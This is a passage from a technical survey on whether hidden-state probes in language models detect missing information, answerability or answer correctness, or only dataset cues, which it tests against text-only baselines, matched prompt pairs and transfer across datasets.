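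A highly selective probe can therefore still rely on a dataset artifact. Like a genuine signal, an artifact correlates with the real labels but not with random ones. Shuffling labels within groups exposes an artifact only if the researcher suspected it and grouped the questions by it.

### What a text-only baseline adds

With a text-only baseline, the researcher doesn't have to name the cue in advance. A classifier trained on the words will find whichever words predict the label. It should use the same labels and the same division into training and test questions as the probe, and the number to report is the probe's margin over the best such classifier:

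$$\text{margin} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max_k A_{\text{text},k}$$

The best score among the text-only baselines matters because any one baseline gives only a lower limit on how well the text predicts the label. A probe can score higher than a bag-of-words classifier that ignores length but lower than a classifier that counts characters. The weakest baseline always predicts the most common label, so a large margin over it shows only that something in the prompt predicts the label.

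Kazei cites two papers on related subjects as also tracing above-chance accuracy to the prompt rather than to the model's internal state: *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) and *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2026).

Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) compared their last-layer probes with classifiers trained on the initial embedding, which is the vector for a token before any layer has added information from the context. They argued, correctly, that this vector should not encode whether a question is answerable. But it can't encode the wording of the question either, so the baseline doesn't measure how well the text alone predicts answerability.

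Their probe reads the hidden state at the first generated token. The initial embedding there represents one token, either the first word of the reply or the marker that starts generation, depending on how the software indexes the step. If it is the start marker, the vector is the same for every prompt, so the classifier must classify every prompt the same way. If it is the first word, the classifier might learn that replies to unanswerable questions begin with "the" a little more often, but it has no access to the question or the passage. OPT-IML may be a partial exception because its input vectors also encode position, which could reveal the prompt's length.

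The comparison therefore shows that the model's layers bring relevant information to that position. It doesn't show whether that information concerns a missing answer or the style of the question, since either kind would have to pass through the layers to get there. A fairer baseline would average the initial embeddings of all the tokens in the question, which comes close to giving the classifier a list of the question's words.

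### ConfabQA

Kazei built a dataset called ConfabQA to measure how much a probe can predict beyond what the text alone predicts. Its questions have no passages, so any missing information is a fact the model never learned. Earlier datasets for this purpose often combined easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model gets most of the older questions right and most of the newer ones wrong, so a probe for correct answers may only be detecting a recent year in the question.

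ConfabQA adds questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. One asks which actor won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968 for *In the Heat of the Night*. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor. The dataset has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 concern obscure ones, and 488 concern later events.

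Qwen3-1.7B answered every question and then graded its own answers in a separate step. It marked 235 as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals, and all the refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. The probe compresses the hidden state at the last prompt token to 16 numbers and applies logistic regression. Kazei trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that each question was in the test set once.

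Four baselines used the same data splits. The simplest was a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the question, which gave more weight to rare words. The second used only simple features, such as the question's length, the number of capitalised words, and which year it names, if any. The third added the subject area to these features. The fourth also added whether the question was well known, obscure or after the cutoff. A person decided which questions were obscure, so this last feature isn't strictly a text feature, and it makes the baseline harder to beat.

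The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B. For the cutoff label, it omits the baseline that receives the category as input, because the category reveals the label.

| What the probe predicts | Commonest label | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event before or after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
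| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 9.6 |

In the training-cutoff task (first row), nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, and the baselines reach 94.0% to 95.2% accuracy from the text alone. The probe's 98.2% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the limit of its own knowledge.

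Most of what the correctness probe predicts about Qwen3-1.7B's mistakes on ConfabQA can also be predicted from the text alone. On pre-cutoff questions, the probe beats the most common label by 32 points but the best baseline by only 3, and its accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data. Kazei repeated the comparison on 30 random samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On all questions, the probe's margin over the best baseline averaged 4.3 points and was above zero in every sample, so it has a small but real advantage there. The margin averaged only 1.3 points on pre-cutoff questions and 1.0 on obscure ones, and fell below zero in some samples of each.

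The refusal probe adds more, with margins of 7.4 and 9.6 points, about four times the variation between parts of the data. The higher figure comes from questions about later events only, so the probe can't be separating older events from newer ones. But the probe predicts only whether the model declined or made something up, not whether information is missing, because the model failed to give the right answer in both classes. Most refusals open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the best results came from the last layer, just before the model chooses its first word.

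Grading also affects the size of these margins. A Gemini model with web search regraded all 784 answers more strictly, agreeing with the original grades on 87% of them. It relabeled 38 answers first graded as refusals as wrong answers. Under the new labels, the refusal probe's margin over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's margin over the same baseline rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The word-based baseline isn't the best one for correctness, so 9.8 overstates what the hidden state adds. Still, the conclusion that hidden states carry more information about refusals than about correctness seems to depend partly on the grader.

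ConfabQA has other weaknesses, most of which Kazei lists. Many questions come from templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in [year]?" An automatic check of the 400 questions with unverified answers found 63 groups of near-duplicates. The random split could put near-duplicates in both the training and test data, which would raise the scores of both the probe and the baselines. The check also found 22 questions with a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 ambiguous ones.

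### Refusals in three models

Kazei also tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how well the text and the probes separate refusals from wrong answers across all of ConfabQA.

| | Commonest label | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 2.2 |

These margins are hard to compare because the baselines leave different amounts of room for improvement. Llama refuses 97.5% of the later questions it fails to answer, so always predicting a refusal is right 91.9% of the time. The probe removes 50% of the best baseline's errors for Gemma, 41% for Qwen and 34% for Llama, so the models are much closer together on this measure. But the Llama result depends on only about a dozen questions and is no larger than the variation between parts of the data.

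Llama's probe beat the best baseline at predicting refusals by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 points on TriviaQA. Its small margin on ConfabQA is therefore due more to how predictable refusals are in that dataset than to Llama's hidden states.

### Larger margins for correct answers

The result for correct answers was also different on PopQA and TriviaQA. In samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6.

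Part of Llama's margin could come from refusals, since they count as incorrect answers and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions. Kazei repeated the test on attempted answers only, and most of the margin remained. The table gives accuracy in percent, and always predicting the same label would score 50.

| | Best text baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 79.2 | 3.3 |
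| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6 | 82.4 | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 69.4 | 9.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5 | 74.2 | 17.7 |

Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much more information about correctness than Qwen's. Kazei suggests this is because one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong. The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a stage. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei acknowledges that the models also differ in other ways.

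The accuracies support this conclusion less strongly than the margins do. On PopQA, the two probes are 3.2 points apart, while the text baselines are 14.3 points apart. So about four fifths of the difference in margin exists because the question's text predicts Qwen's successes much better than Llama's. Llama's lower baseline makes its margin larger, though Kazei mentions it as if it counted against this explanation. On TriviaQA, a little over half of the difference comes from the probes.

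A small margin can therefore mean that the text is very informative, even if the hidden states are too. If some of PopQA's question templates are much easier for Qwen than others, a text classifier can learn which ones, and information about the same pattern in the hidden states doesn't increase the margin.

Llama's own margins still show that its hidden states predict correct answers better than these text features do. One plausible reason is that the hidden states reflect how familiar the model is with a name. A word-based classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't tell a famous singer from an obscure one, because most names occur only once, whereas a language model has seen the famous name many times. The model is more likely to know a fact about a familiar name, but it can recognize the name without knowing the fact. PopQA includes popularity figures, which Kazei used to choose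 the questions, and adding these figures to the baseline would test this explanation.

### How much of the margin transfers

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and tested it, unchanged, on the other two. The figures below are average margins over a baseline that always gives the most common label in the test dataset.

| | Same dataset | Other datasets | Share kept |
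|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 15.2 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 | −7.0 | none |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | −1.2 | none |

Llama's probe kept most of its margin, and in five of the six transfers it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Gemma's did badly mainly because of PopQA, where a probe trained on ConfabQA was right only 38.3% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 80.2%. A cue that occurs only in the training dataset would explain accuracy this low, but a badly placed threshold could also cause it.

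The 81% is easy to misread because it isn't a comparison between the probe and the text. Llama correctly answered 80.7% of ConfabQA's questions about events before the cutoff, but only 0.2% of those about later events. A rule that checks only whether the event came after the cutoff would therefore predict correctness with 92.6% accuracy. On the same questions, the probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA reached 94.0% and 93.8%, which is about 24 points above always guessing the most common label but just over 1 point above the date rule.

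These probes can't have learned ConfabQA's mix of years from the other datasets, so they must have picked up something the datasets share. This may be a representation of whether Llama has the fact, or it may be a tendency to refuse, because refusals make up most of Llama's incorrect answers on both PopQA and ConfabQA. Kazei removed the refusals when testing each dataset separately, but the transfer figures include them.

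### A stronger baseline shrinks the margin

The choice of text classifier can determine whether a probe appears to add anything. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied correctness in a different setting, the written solutions of two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each model and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe is a small nonlinear neural network that takes in hidden states from each step of the solution.

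The researchers' baseline used eleven features of the written solution, such as how often it checks or abandons earlier work, where the final answer appears, and sentence length. Before testing the probes, they decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC exceeded the best baseline's by 0.05.

| AUROC for a correct final answer | 4 billion | 8 billion |
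|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Text features, decision trees | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probe missed the threshold at both sizes, with a margin of just under 0.04. Against a logistic regression on the same eleven features, the margins would have been about 0.06 and 0.07, and the probe would have passed. Kazei's text baselines are all logistic regressions, so a more flexible classifier might well reduce Kazei's margins too. Kazei describes the baselines as probably a lower bound on what the text can predict.

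A probe can also do worse than a rule based on a single feature. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to find the step after which the model could no longer recover from a mistake. In the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of cases. A rule based only on the solution's length, which always picked a step the same fraction of the way through, did so in 46.9%. The probe did not beat this rule in any of ten runs.

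Comparing a probe's score with a text classifier's can understate what the hidden state adds as well as exaggerate it. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 questions right. If they succeed on the same 80, the hidden state appears to add nothing. If the probe instead gets 15 of the classifier's 20 failures right and fails on 15 questions that the classifier got right, their scores are still equal, but the two together might do much better than either alone. A better test is to give the classifier the probe's score as an extra feature. When Subhnil and colleagues did this, the AUROC of the text baseline rose by between 0.034 and 0.041. Their hidden states therefore contained information that the baseline's eleven features missed, even though the probe failed the test it was given.

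### When the text contains real evidence

A reasonable objection to subtracting what the text predicts is that this can remove good evidence along with the artifacts. For example, a model trained on data up to 2024 is unlikely to know the answer to a question about an event in 2025. If the model uses the year to infer that it lacks the answer, a probe that detects the result is detecting missing information. But a text classifier can use the year too, so subtracting its score also removes this evidence.

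The objection is right that a small margin over a text classifier doesn't prove that a probe relies on an artifact. A hidden state contains no information about the label that isn't in the prompt, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. On SQuAD 2.0, the system in Asai and Choi's comparison that was given both the question and the document was more accurate than the linear probes on Gemma 2. This doesn't suggest that the probes rely on an artifact, because the system could use the question to check whether the document contained the answer.

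A useful baseline for answerability should be unable to check whether the passage answers the question. It can use the question alone, the passage alone, their lengths, and the number of words they share. If a probe clearly beats the best classifier trained on these features, the features cannot explain its whole score. If it doesn't, the probe may still be detecting missing information, but its score isn't evidence that it is.

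It is harder to say which features are fair when questions have no passage. Qwen3-1.7B answered 77% of ConfabQA's older history questions correctly but only 27% of those on cinema. A classifier that relies on film vocabulary therefore picks up a real weakness of the model, but it can't distinguish the film questions the model can answer from those it can't. The claim that a model detects missing information is about individual questions. The margin on ConfabQA's obscure questions is the closest test of that claim, and for Qwen3-1.7B that margin is about zero.

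Adding the missing fact to the prompt can be a better test than a stronger baseline of whether a probe detects missing information or dataset artifacts. If the added sentence names the director of a film from 2025, the prompt still contains the year and the film vocabulary, so a probe that depends on them should still classify the question as unanswerable.

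## Matched requests with and without the needed detail

Two prompts form a matched pair if they are alike except that one lacks a fact needed for the answer. Random pairs are a weaker test because a probe that separates restaurant bookings from unanswerable questions about astronomy could be responding to topic, tone or length. If a researcher deletes the date from a booking request, the two versions still have the same topic and tone, so topic and tone can't explain a difference in the probe's score.

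Matching removes every cue that the edit leaves unchanged, including cues nobody noticed, which balancing a dataset by hand cannot do. Sion (2026) proves a simple version of this in *Before the Choice*. A classifier that sees only what the two requests in a pair have in common must give both the same label. Because the correct labels differ, it can get at most one right per pair, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

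The same reasoning applies to a difference-of-means direction. Let $h_i^-$ be the hidden state for the incomplete version of request $i$, and $h_i^+$ the state for the complete version. With $N$ pairs, the direction is

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^- - h_i^+\right)$$

The topic cancels only approximately in each pair, because a real hidden state isn't exactly the sum of a part for the topic and a part for everything else. Whatever the edit changes remains in $v$, and that usually includes more than the missing fact.

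### A booking without its date

An invented example is the request "Book a table for four by the window at Rossi's on 14 March at 7 pm." Deleting "on 14 March" makes it impossible to fulfil without a guess, but also makes it three words shorter and removes the only month name. The table adds four control versions and shows how two crude rules would classify all six. A request is incomplete under the length rule if it has fewer than 15 words, and under the date rule if it contains no date.

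| Version | Words | Truth | Length rule | Date rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 16 | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| "on 14 March" deleted | 13 | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| "on 14 March" replaced with "if you can" | 16 | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete |
| "by the window" deleted, date kept | 13 | Complete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Date deleted, but "The dinner has moved to 14 March." added in front | 20 | Complete | Complete | Complete |
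| Date deleted, but "The dinner has moved from 14 March." added in front | 20 | Incomplete | Complete | Incorrectly complete |

Both rules classify the first two versions perfectly. The length rule fails on the version with neutral filler of equal length and on the one that deletes a detail the booking doesn't need. The date rule gets both of these right and fails only on the last version, which mentions a date without saying when the dinner is. A probe that detects missing information should score that version high and the version with "to" low, although they differ by a single word.

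Each control can introduce a cue of its own. A probe can learn the phrase "if you can" if it appears only in incomplete requests, so some complete requests need it too. A researcher should also match length in tokens, not just words. The word "from" could also become a cue unless some complete requests use it, for example by saying that the dinner has moved from 14 March to 20 March.

Varying which detail is missing matters just as much. A probe trained only on missing dates may learn to detect requests without dates, and would flag "Turn off the kitchen light", which doesn't need one. Including requests like this in the training data removes the shortcut. Testing on requests that lack a different detail, such as the number of guests, shows whether the probe has learned anything more general.

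### Splitting and scoring pairs

Both halves of a pair should go into the same split, either training or test, because separating them can bias the result in either direction. If the complete booking is in the training data and its incomplete twin is in the test data, a probe that memorises bookings will label the twin complete because their hidden states are so similar, which makes the probe look worse than it is. With six versions of each booking, the bias can also go the other way, because a probe that has memorised one incomplete version may correctly label another version of the same booking without having learned anything about dates in general.

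Pairs also complicate the baseline. It is tempting to count the pairs in which the probe classifies both halves correctly and to compare the result with 25%, the rate for two independent coin flips. But the two verdicts are rarely independent. If the probe is right half the time on each version, the share of pairs with both halves right is

$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.25 + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance between being right on one half and being right on the other. It can lie anywhere from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. A useless probe that always gives both halves the same verdict never gets both right. One that always gives them opposite verdicts, but guesses which is which, gets both right half the time.

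Sion encountered this problem in an experiment on simple symbolic worlds, where a probe had to identify which of two paths, neither chosen by the model, would continue. Simulations showed that 25% was the wrong baseline, so Sion switched to accuracy on individual worlds, with a baseline of 50%. Under the strictest matching, the probe scored 52.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance ($p=0.18$).

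For answerability, a simple alternative is the share of pairs in which the incomplete version gets the higher score. This measure needs no threshold, and a booking that scores high for an unrelated reason doesn't distort it, because the same reason usually raises the scores of both versions. A probe that relied on length would still get nearly 100%, so this measure doesn't replace the controls.

### Replaced observations in "You Only Pass Once"

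Replacing a passage keeps the question constant but can change the topic. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with this weakness, although the benchmark also has useful controls. Their system uses a difference-of-means direction to decide whether to abstain, and a separate trained network edits the hidden states to improve the answers. They call that network the "probe", but it isn't an answerability probe in the usual sense.

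The benchmark is built from αNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two observations and chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item appears in four versions. One has both observations, two have one observation each, and the last replaces both with unrelated text. Luo and colleagues count the first three as answerable and the last as unanswerable.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the editing network switched off, the direction separated complete items from those containing unrelated text with an AUROC of 0.962. It reached 0.919 on HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing plausible continuations that was not used to fit the direction. These scores could reflect a mismatch in topic. Suppose the observations say that Anna left her bicycle outside and had to walk to work the next day, and one explanation is that someone stole it. If the replacement text is about baking bread, a simple check for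 shared names or words can identify the unanswerable version.

The one-observation versions help distinguish unanswerability from short length. They are shorter than the complete item but still answerable, so a direction that flags short prompts would wrongly flag them too. But the AUROC leaves them out, comparing only the complete items with the fully replaced ones.

Luo and colleagues use all four versions to calculate a "three-way accuracy", which counts correct answers on the answerable versions and abstentions on the unanswerable one. It rose from 0.375 for the unmodified 1.5B model to 0.753 for their system. A model that never abstained would score 0.38 if it answered 51% of the answerable versions correctly, which is about the unmodified model's accuracy on αNLI. A model that abstained on every unanswerable version and no others would score 0.79 if it answered 72.5% of the answerable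 versions correctly, which is the accuracy with the editing network. The system's abstentions must therefore be mostly right. But all three answerable versions keep at least one relevant observation, so a check for topic mismatch could produce the same abstentions.

A better unanswerable version would say that Anna owns a bicycle and went to work the next day. It keeps the person and the topic but removes the reason to prefer one explanation. Keeping the topic can matter a great deal. The T5-XL model that Abdumalikov and colleagues trained on random passages almost never abstained when a related passage lacked the answer.

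Luo and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.836 for the 1.5B model on SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions to fit the passage. This is lower than the αNLI score, as expected if topic mismatch makes the αNLI task easier. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate that effect.

### Ambiguous questions and "ambiguity neurons"

Rewriting a question to add a missing detail keeps its topic but can change its length and style. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs from two datasets. The rewrite of AmbigQA's "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" specifies the NBA game, and the rewrite of a SituatedQA question about who was president in 1989 adds a country. In both examples, the clear version is two words longer.

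The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They averaged the hidden states over all prompt tokens, trained a logistic regression probe on 400 questions of each class, and tested it on 1,000 of each. They ranked the coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons, by the size of their weights in the probe. They then added random noise to the top-ranked neurons and kept the few whose disruption reduced the probe's performance most. This left one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. A new probe trained on only those neurons was nearly as accurate as the one trained on the full hidden state.

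| Accuracy in percent | AmbigQA, full probe | AmbigQA, selected neurons | SituatedQA, full probe | SituatedQA, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.3 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

The baselines scored between 47% and 62%. They were based on asking the model whether the question was ambiguous, checking its reply for a clarifying question, or measuring how much its uncertainty fell after a rewrite. The paper reports no bag-of-words or length baseline, which would measure how well a question's wording or length predicts its label.

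Length could matter more than usual because of the averaging. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, and that these values barely change with the input. In Mistral-7B, they occur in coordinate 2070. Zhang and colleagues' single "ambiguity neuron" in Mistral is also number 2070. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so a match by chance would be very unlikely.

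Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that when a special start token comes first, Mistral-7B's massive activation moves to that token. If it has the value $M$, and the same coordinate is close to zero at the other tokens, then averaging over a prompt with $T$ tokens gives

$$\bar h_{2070}\approx\frac{M}{T}$$

If $M$ were 300, the average would be 30 for a 10-token prompt and 25 for a 12-token prompt. The neuron's average would therefore measure prompt length, even though its value at the start token is the same for every question.

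This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Sun and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's massive activations first appear at layer 2, which fits the finding that probe accuracy levels off before layer 5. If clear questions are longer in both datasets, the explanation would also account for why the same neuron works on both. But the studies may have used different versions of Mistral, and the corresponding neurons in Llama and Gemma still need checking.

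The length explanation also has a problem, because an ambiguous question is often longer than the clear version of another question. Adding two words would probably not be enough to classify 90% of all questions correctly. Either the typical rewrite adds much more than these examples suggest, or the neuron also reflects something else. Testing a classifier that sees only the number of tokens would help settle this, as would adding harmless words to an ambiguous question, such as "Who, by the way, was the president in 1989?" If the neuron responds to these words as it does to an added country, it is tracking length.

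Zhang and colleagues also tested their neuron probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. The probes classified 89% to 99% of them as clear, but a rule based only on question length could do the same if those questions are long. In a second check, steering the selected neurons made the models abstain on 12% to 52% of ambiguous questions that they had previously answered. However, the researchers built the steering vector by comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined with clear ones, so the vector may encode a tendency to decline, regardless of what the neurons normally represent.

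### Ambiguous instructions

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) also study what they call ambiguous prompts in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*. They vary the instruction that accompanies a question, for example by asking "Is this answerable?" or by giving no instruction, but they don't remove a detail from the user's request.

Their method needs no trained probe. It runs the model on a question with its passage and then on the question alone. At each layer, it converts the hidden states into word probabilities and measures how surprising the question's own words are. The score is the total reduction in surprise that the passage brings:

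$$\mathcal{L}I=\sum_{\ell}\big[H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C)\big]$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the average surprise at layer $\ell$, $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the passage and $\varnothing$ is an empty passage. A low score counts as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

Comparing the same question with and without a passage holds the question's wording constant, but word overlap between the two can still affect the score. A passage that repeats the question's words makes them easier to predict, even if it doesn't contain the answer. An unrelated passage helps much less. The method could therefore perform well on off-topic passages without detecting missing information.

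Without an added instruction, the new method classified 74.8% of SQuAD questions and 55.9% of Natural Questions correctly. Kim and colleagues report that this beats the probing method of Slobodkin and colleagues, for which they give 51.8% and 55.2% at the last layer. The comparison is hard to trust because they give that method a first-layer accuracy of only 26.1% on SQuAD and 17.0% on Natural Questions, far below chance for two balanced classes. Reversing its first-layer classifications would give 73.9% on SQuAD and 83.0% on Natural Questions, the latter far above the new method's 55.9%.

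The averages on 100 examples from QuAC, a dataset of conversations about a passage, are also odd. With the instruction "Is this question answerable?", answerable questions scored 0.322 and unanswerable ones 0.321. With "Do you like your answer?", the gap was 0.184. A measure of missing information should arguably separate the two groups best when the instruction is about answerability.

### Missing premises in mathematics

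Maths problems are well suited to matched pairs because a reader can check which quantities a solution needs. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) introduces CRITIC-math, a benchmark of incomplete problems made from complete ones and checked by hand. In one original problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and the task is to find its speed in inches per second. The missing-goal version drops the question, and the missing-premise version states only that the bicycle is travelling.

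The benchmark tests whether models ask for the missing information, not whether a probe can detect the gap. Researchers probing these pairs would need to control for obvious cues, because removing the goal removes the question itself and removing the premise removes the only number. Saying that a bicycle with 20 gears is travelling would restore a number without making the problem solvable.

Existing probe studies come close to this test but don't quite perform it. Liu and colleagues' probe may only detect the model's own remarks about the missing detail, and in Heindrich and colleagues' equations, an undefined letter reveals the label. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model will eventually solve a problem after asking a teacher questions. A model can fail to solve a complete problem, so this label doesn't identify missing premises.

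### Requests to agents

Agents are models that use tools such as search engines or booking systems. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether hidden states encode which capabilities a request needs. They gave each request three labels:

- whether the information has to come from an external source
- whether the task requires processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison
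- whether the request changes something, for example by making a booking

The three labels give eight combinations. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each label on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B and three text baselines.

| | 920 ordinary requests | 220 requests with misleading cues |
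|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and short character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.1 | 37.3 |

In one misleading request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probe's advantage over the best baseline grows from 8 points on ordinary requests to about 22 on misleading ones, so it captures something the baselines miss. But its accuracy falls by more than 33 points, which suggests that it relies partly on the same surface cues as the baselines. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests and another language model screened them, so their misleading cues may not resemble those in real requests.

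Some of Choo and colleagues' data is close to a matched design. They generated families of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of labels. They kept each family on one side of the train-test split and tested on some new domains. This design prevents a scenario's topic from revealing the label. But half of the training requests came from a separate collection in which some labels are associated with particular benchmarks and styles, and the researchers acknowledge that artifacts may remain.

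None of these labels means that information is missing. One of their examples asks to buy a one-way economy ticket from Los Angeles to New York for March 14th. Fulfilling it requires external information and changes something in the world, but the request is complete enough to start a search. Deleting the date would leave all three labels unchanged, so a perfect probe for these labels would classify the complete and incomplete requests the same way.

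The label for external information is the closest to answerability, and the probe's advantage is smaller on this label. On the 77 misleading requests that target it, the probe was right 72.7% of the time and the best text baseline 64.9%, a difference of six requests.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also studies whether a model needs outside help. It labels a task as needing a tool if the model fails the task without one. Probes on six models predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. But needing a tool is different from lacking information from the user. A difficult calculation can require a tool even if the user supplied every number, and a booking request without a date is incomplete regardless of which tools the agent has.

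*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a tool call is correct from the hidden state at the end of the generated call. If a request omits the date for a booking and the model invents one, the invented date is already in the text by then. Accurate predictions would therefore show that the hidden state reflects an error in the call, but not that the model detected the missing date before writing it.

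The closest experiment to a matched pair changes the available tools and keeps the request the same. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests 15 requests with a full list of tools and again without the tool each request called for. It uses the hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict which replacement tool the model will name. Across models, only one of the two states gave the right prediction in 21 cases at the last layer, and in 18 of those it was the state from the shortened list. At the layer with the strongest signal, the state from the shortened list was right in 10 of 12 such cases.

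This shows that the hidden state changes with the tool list even when the request doesn't. Because the prediction is about which remaining tool the model will choose, it doesn't show whether the state encodes that a tool is missing. To test that, a researcher could train a probe to detect when the needed tool is missing and then, as a control, delete a tool the request doesn't need.

I have found no published test of an answerability probe on matched agent requests, although work on underspecified coding tasks may contain one. For such a test, StateAlign's rewritten requests, such as the weather query without its city, could supply the incomplete request in each pair, and the same filler, deletion and restoration controls would apply.

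## Whether answerability probes work on datasets they were not trained on

Researchers have tested answerability probes on datasets they weren't trained on more often than on matched pairs. If a probe relies on a cue from its training data, such as the word "never" in SQuAD 2.0, its score should fall towards chance on a dataset where that cue doesn't predict the label.

Slobodkin and colleagues took the classifiers from their 2023 experiment, each trained on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions or MuSiQue, and tested them on the other datasets. The F1 scores fell but stayed well above those of classifiers trained on the first layer. The researchers concluded that the probes largely detect something more abstract than the shallow features of one dataset.

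The first-layer classifiers are a weak baseline. Under the ordinary prompt they scored between 15 and 48, and always answering "unanswerable" scores higher than that on all three datasets. A transferred probe could score 60 on Natural Questions, well above the first-layer range of 23 to 42, and still do much worse than always answering "unanswerable", which scores 82. The first-layer classifiers also had almost no access to the wording, so a probe that beats them could still be relying on cues that the datasets share.

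### Uneven transfer in Gemma 2

Heindrich and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions and tested them on four other datasets. Two were BoolQ_3L and the simple one-sentence questions written by Sulem and colleagues. Heindrich and colleagues wrote templates for the other two, one with equations that may contain an undefined letter and one that asks for the age of a real or invented actor.

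The probes were right 85% to 90% of the time on new SQuAD questions. At layer 31 they also did well on the equations but badly on the actors. Results were generally worse at layer 20, including on the equations.

The failure on invented celebrities doesn't show that the probe cannot detect missing information. Neither version of that prompt gives the actor's age, so a probe that perfectly detected whether the text contains the answer would flag both and score 50%. To do better, a probe would have to detect whether the model recognises the name, which SQuAD 2.0 doesn't train it to do.

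The success on equations is just as ambiguous. An unanswerable SQuAD question often contains a word that is missing from the passage, so a probe that responds to words or letters without a match could succeed on both SQuAD and the equations. It would fail on the actors, because the name appears in the text whether the actor is real or invented.

Probes transferred considerably worse when trained on BoolQ_3L instead of SQuAD 2.0. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that BoolQ_3L may be of lower quality and covers only one type of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with the passage for a similar question. A probe trained on such pairs may learn to detect mismatched questions and passages, which would not help it detect an undefined letter.

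Transfer also varied a lot when the researchers repeated the training on ten random samples of SQuAD questions, even though the probes' weight vectors were very similar. The threshold may be part of the reason. Two probes with almost the same weights can have slightly different constants, which can change many predictions if many scores on the new dataset lie close to the threshold. The researchers report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so their results can't show whether the probes also ranked the questions differently.

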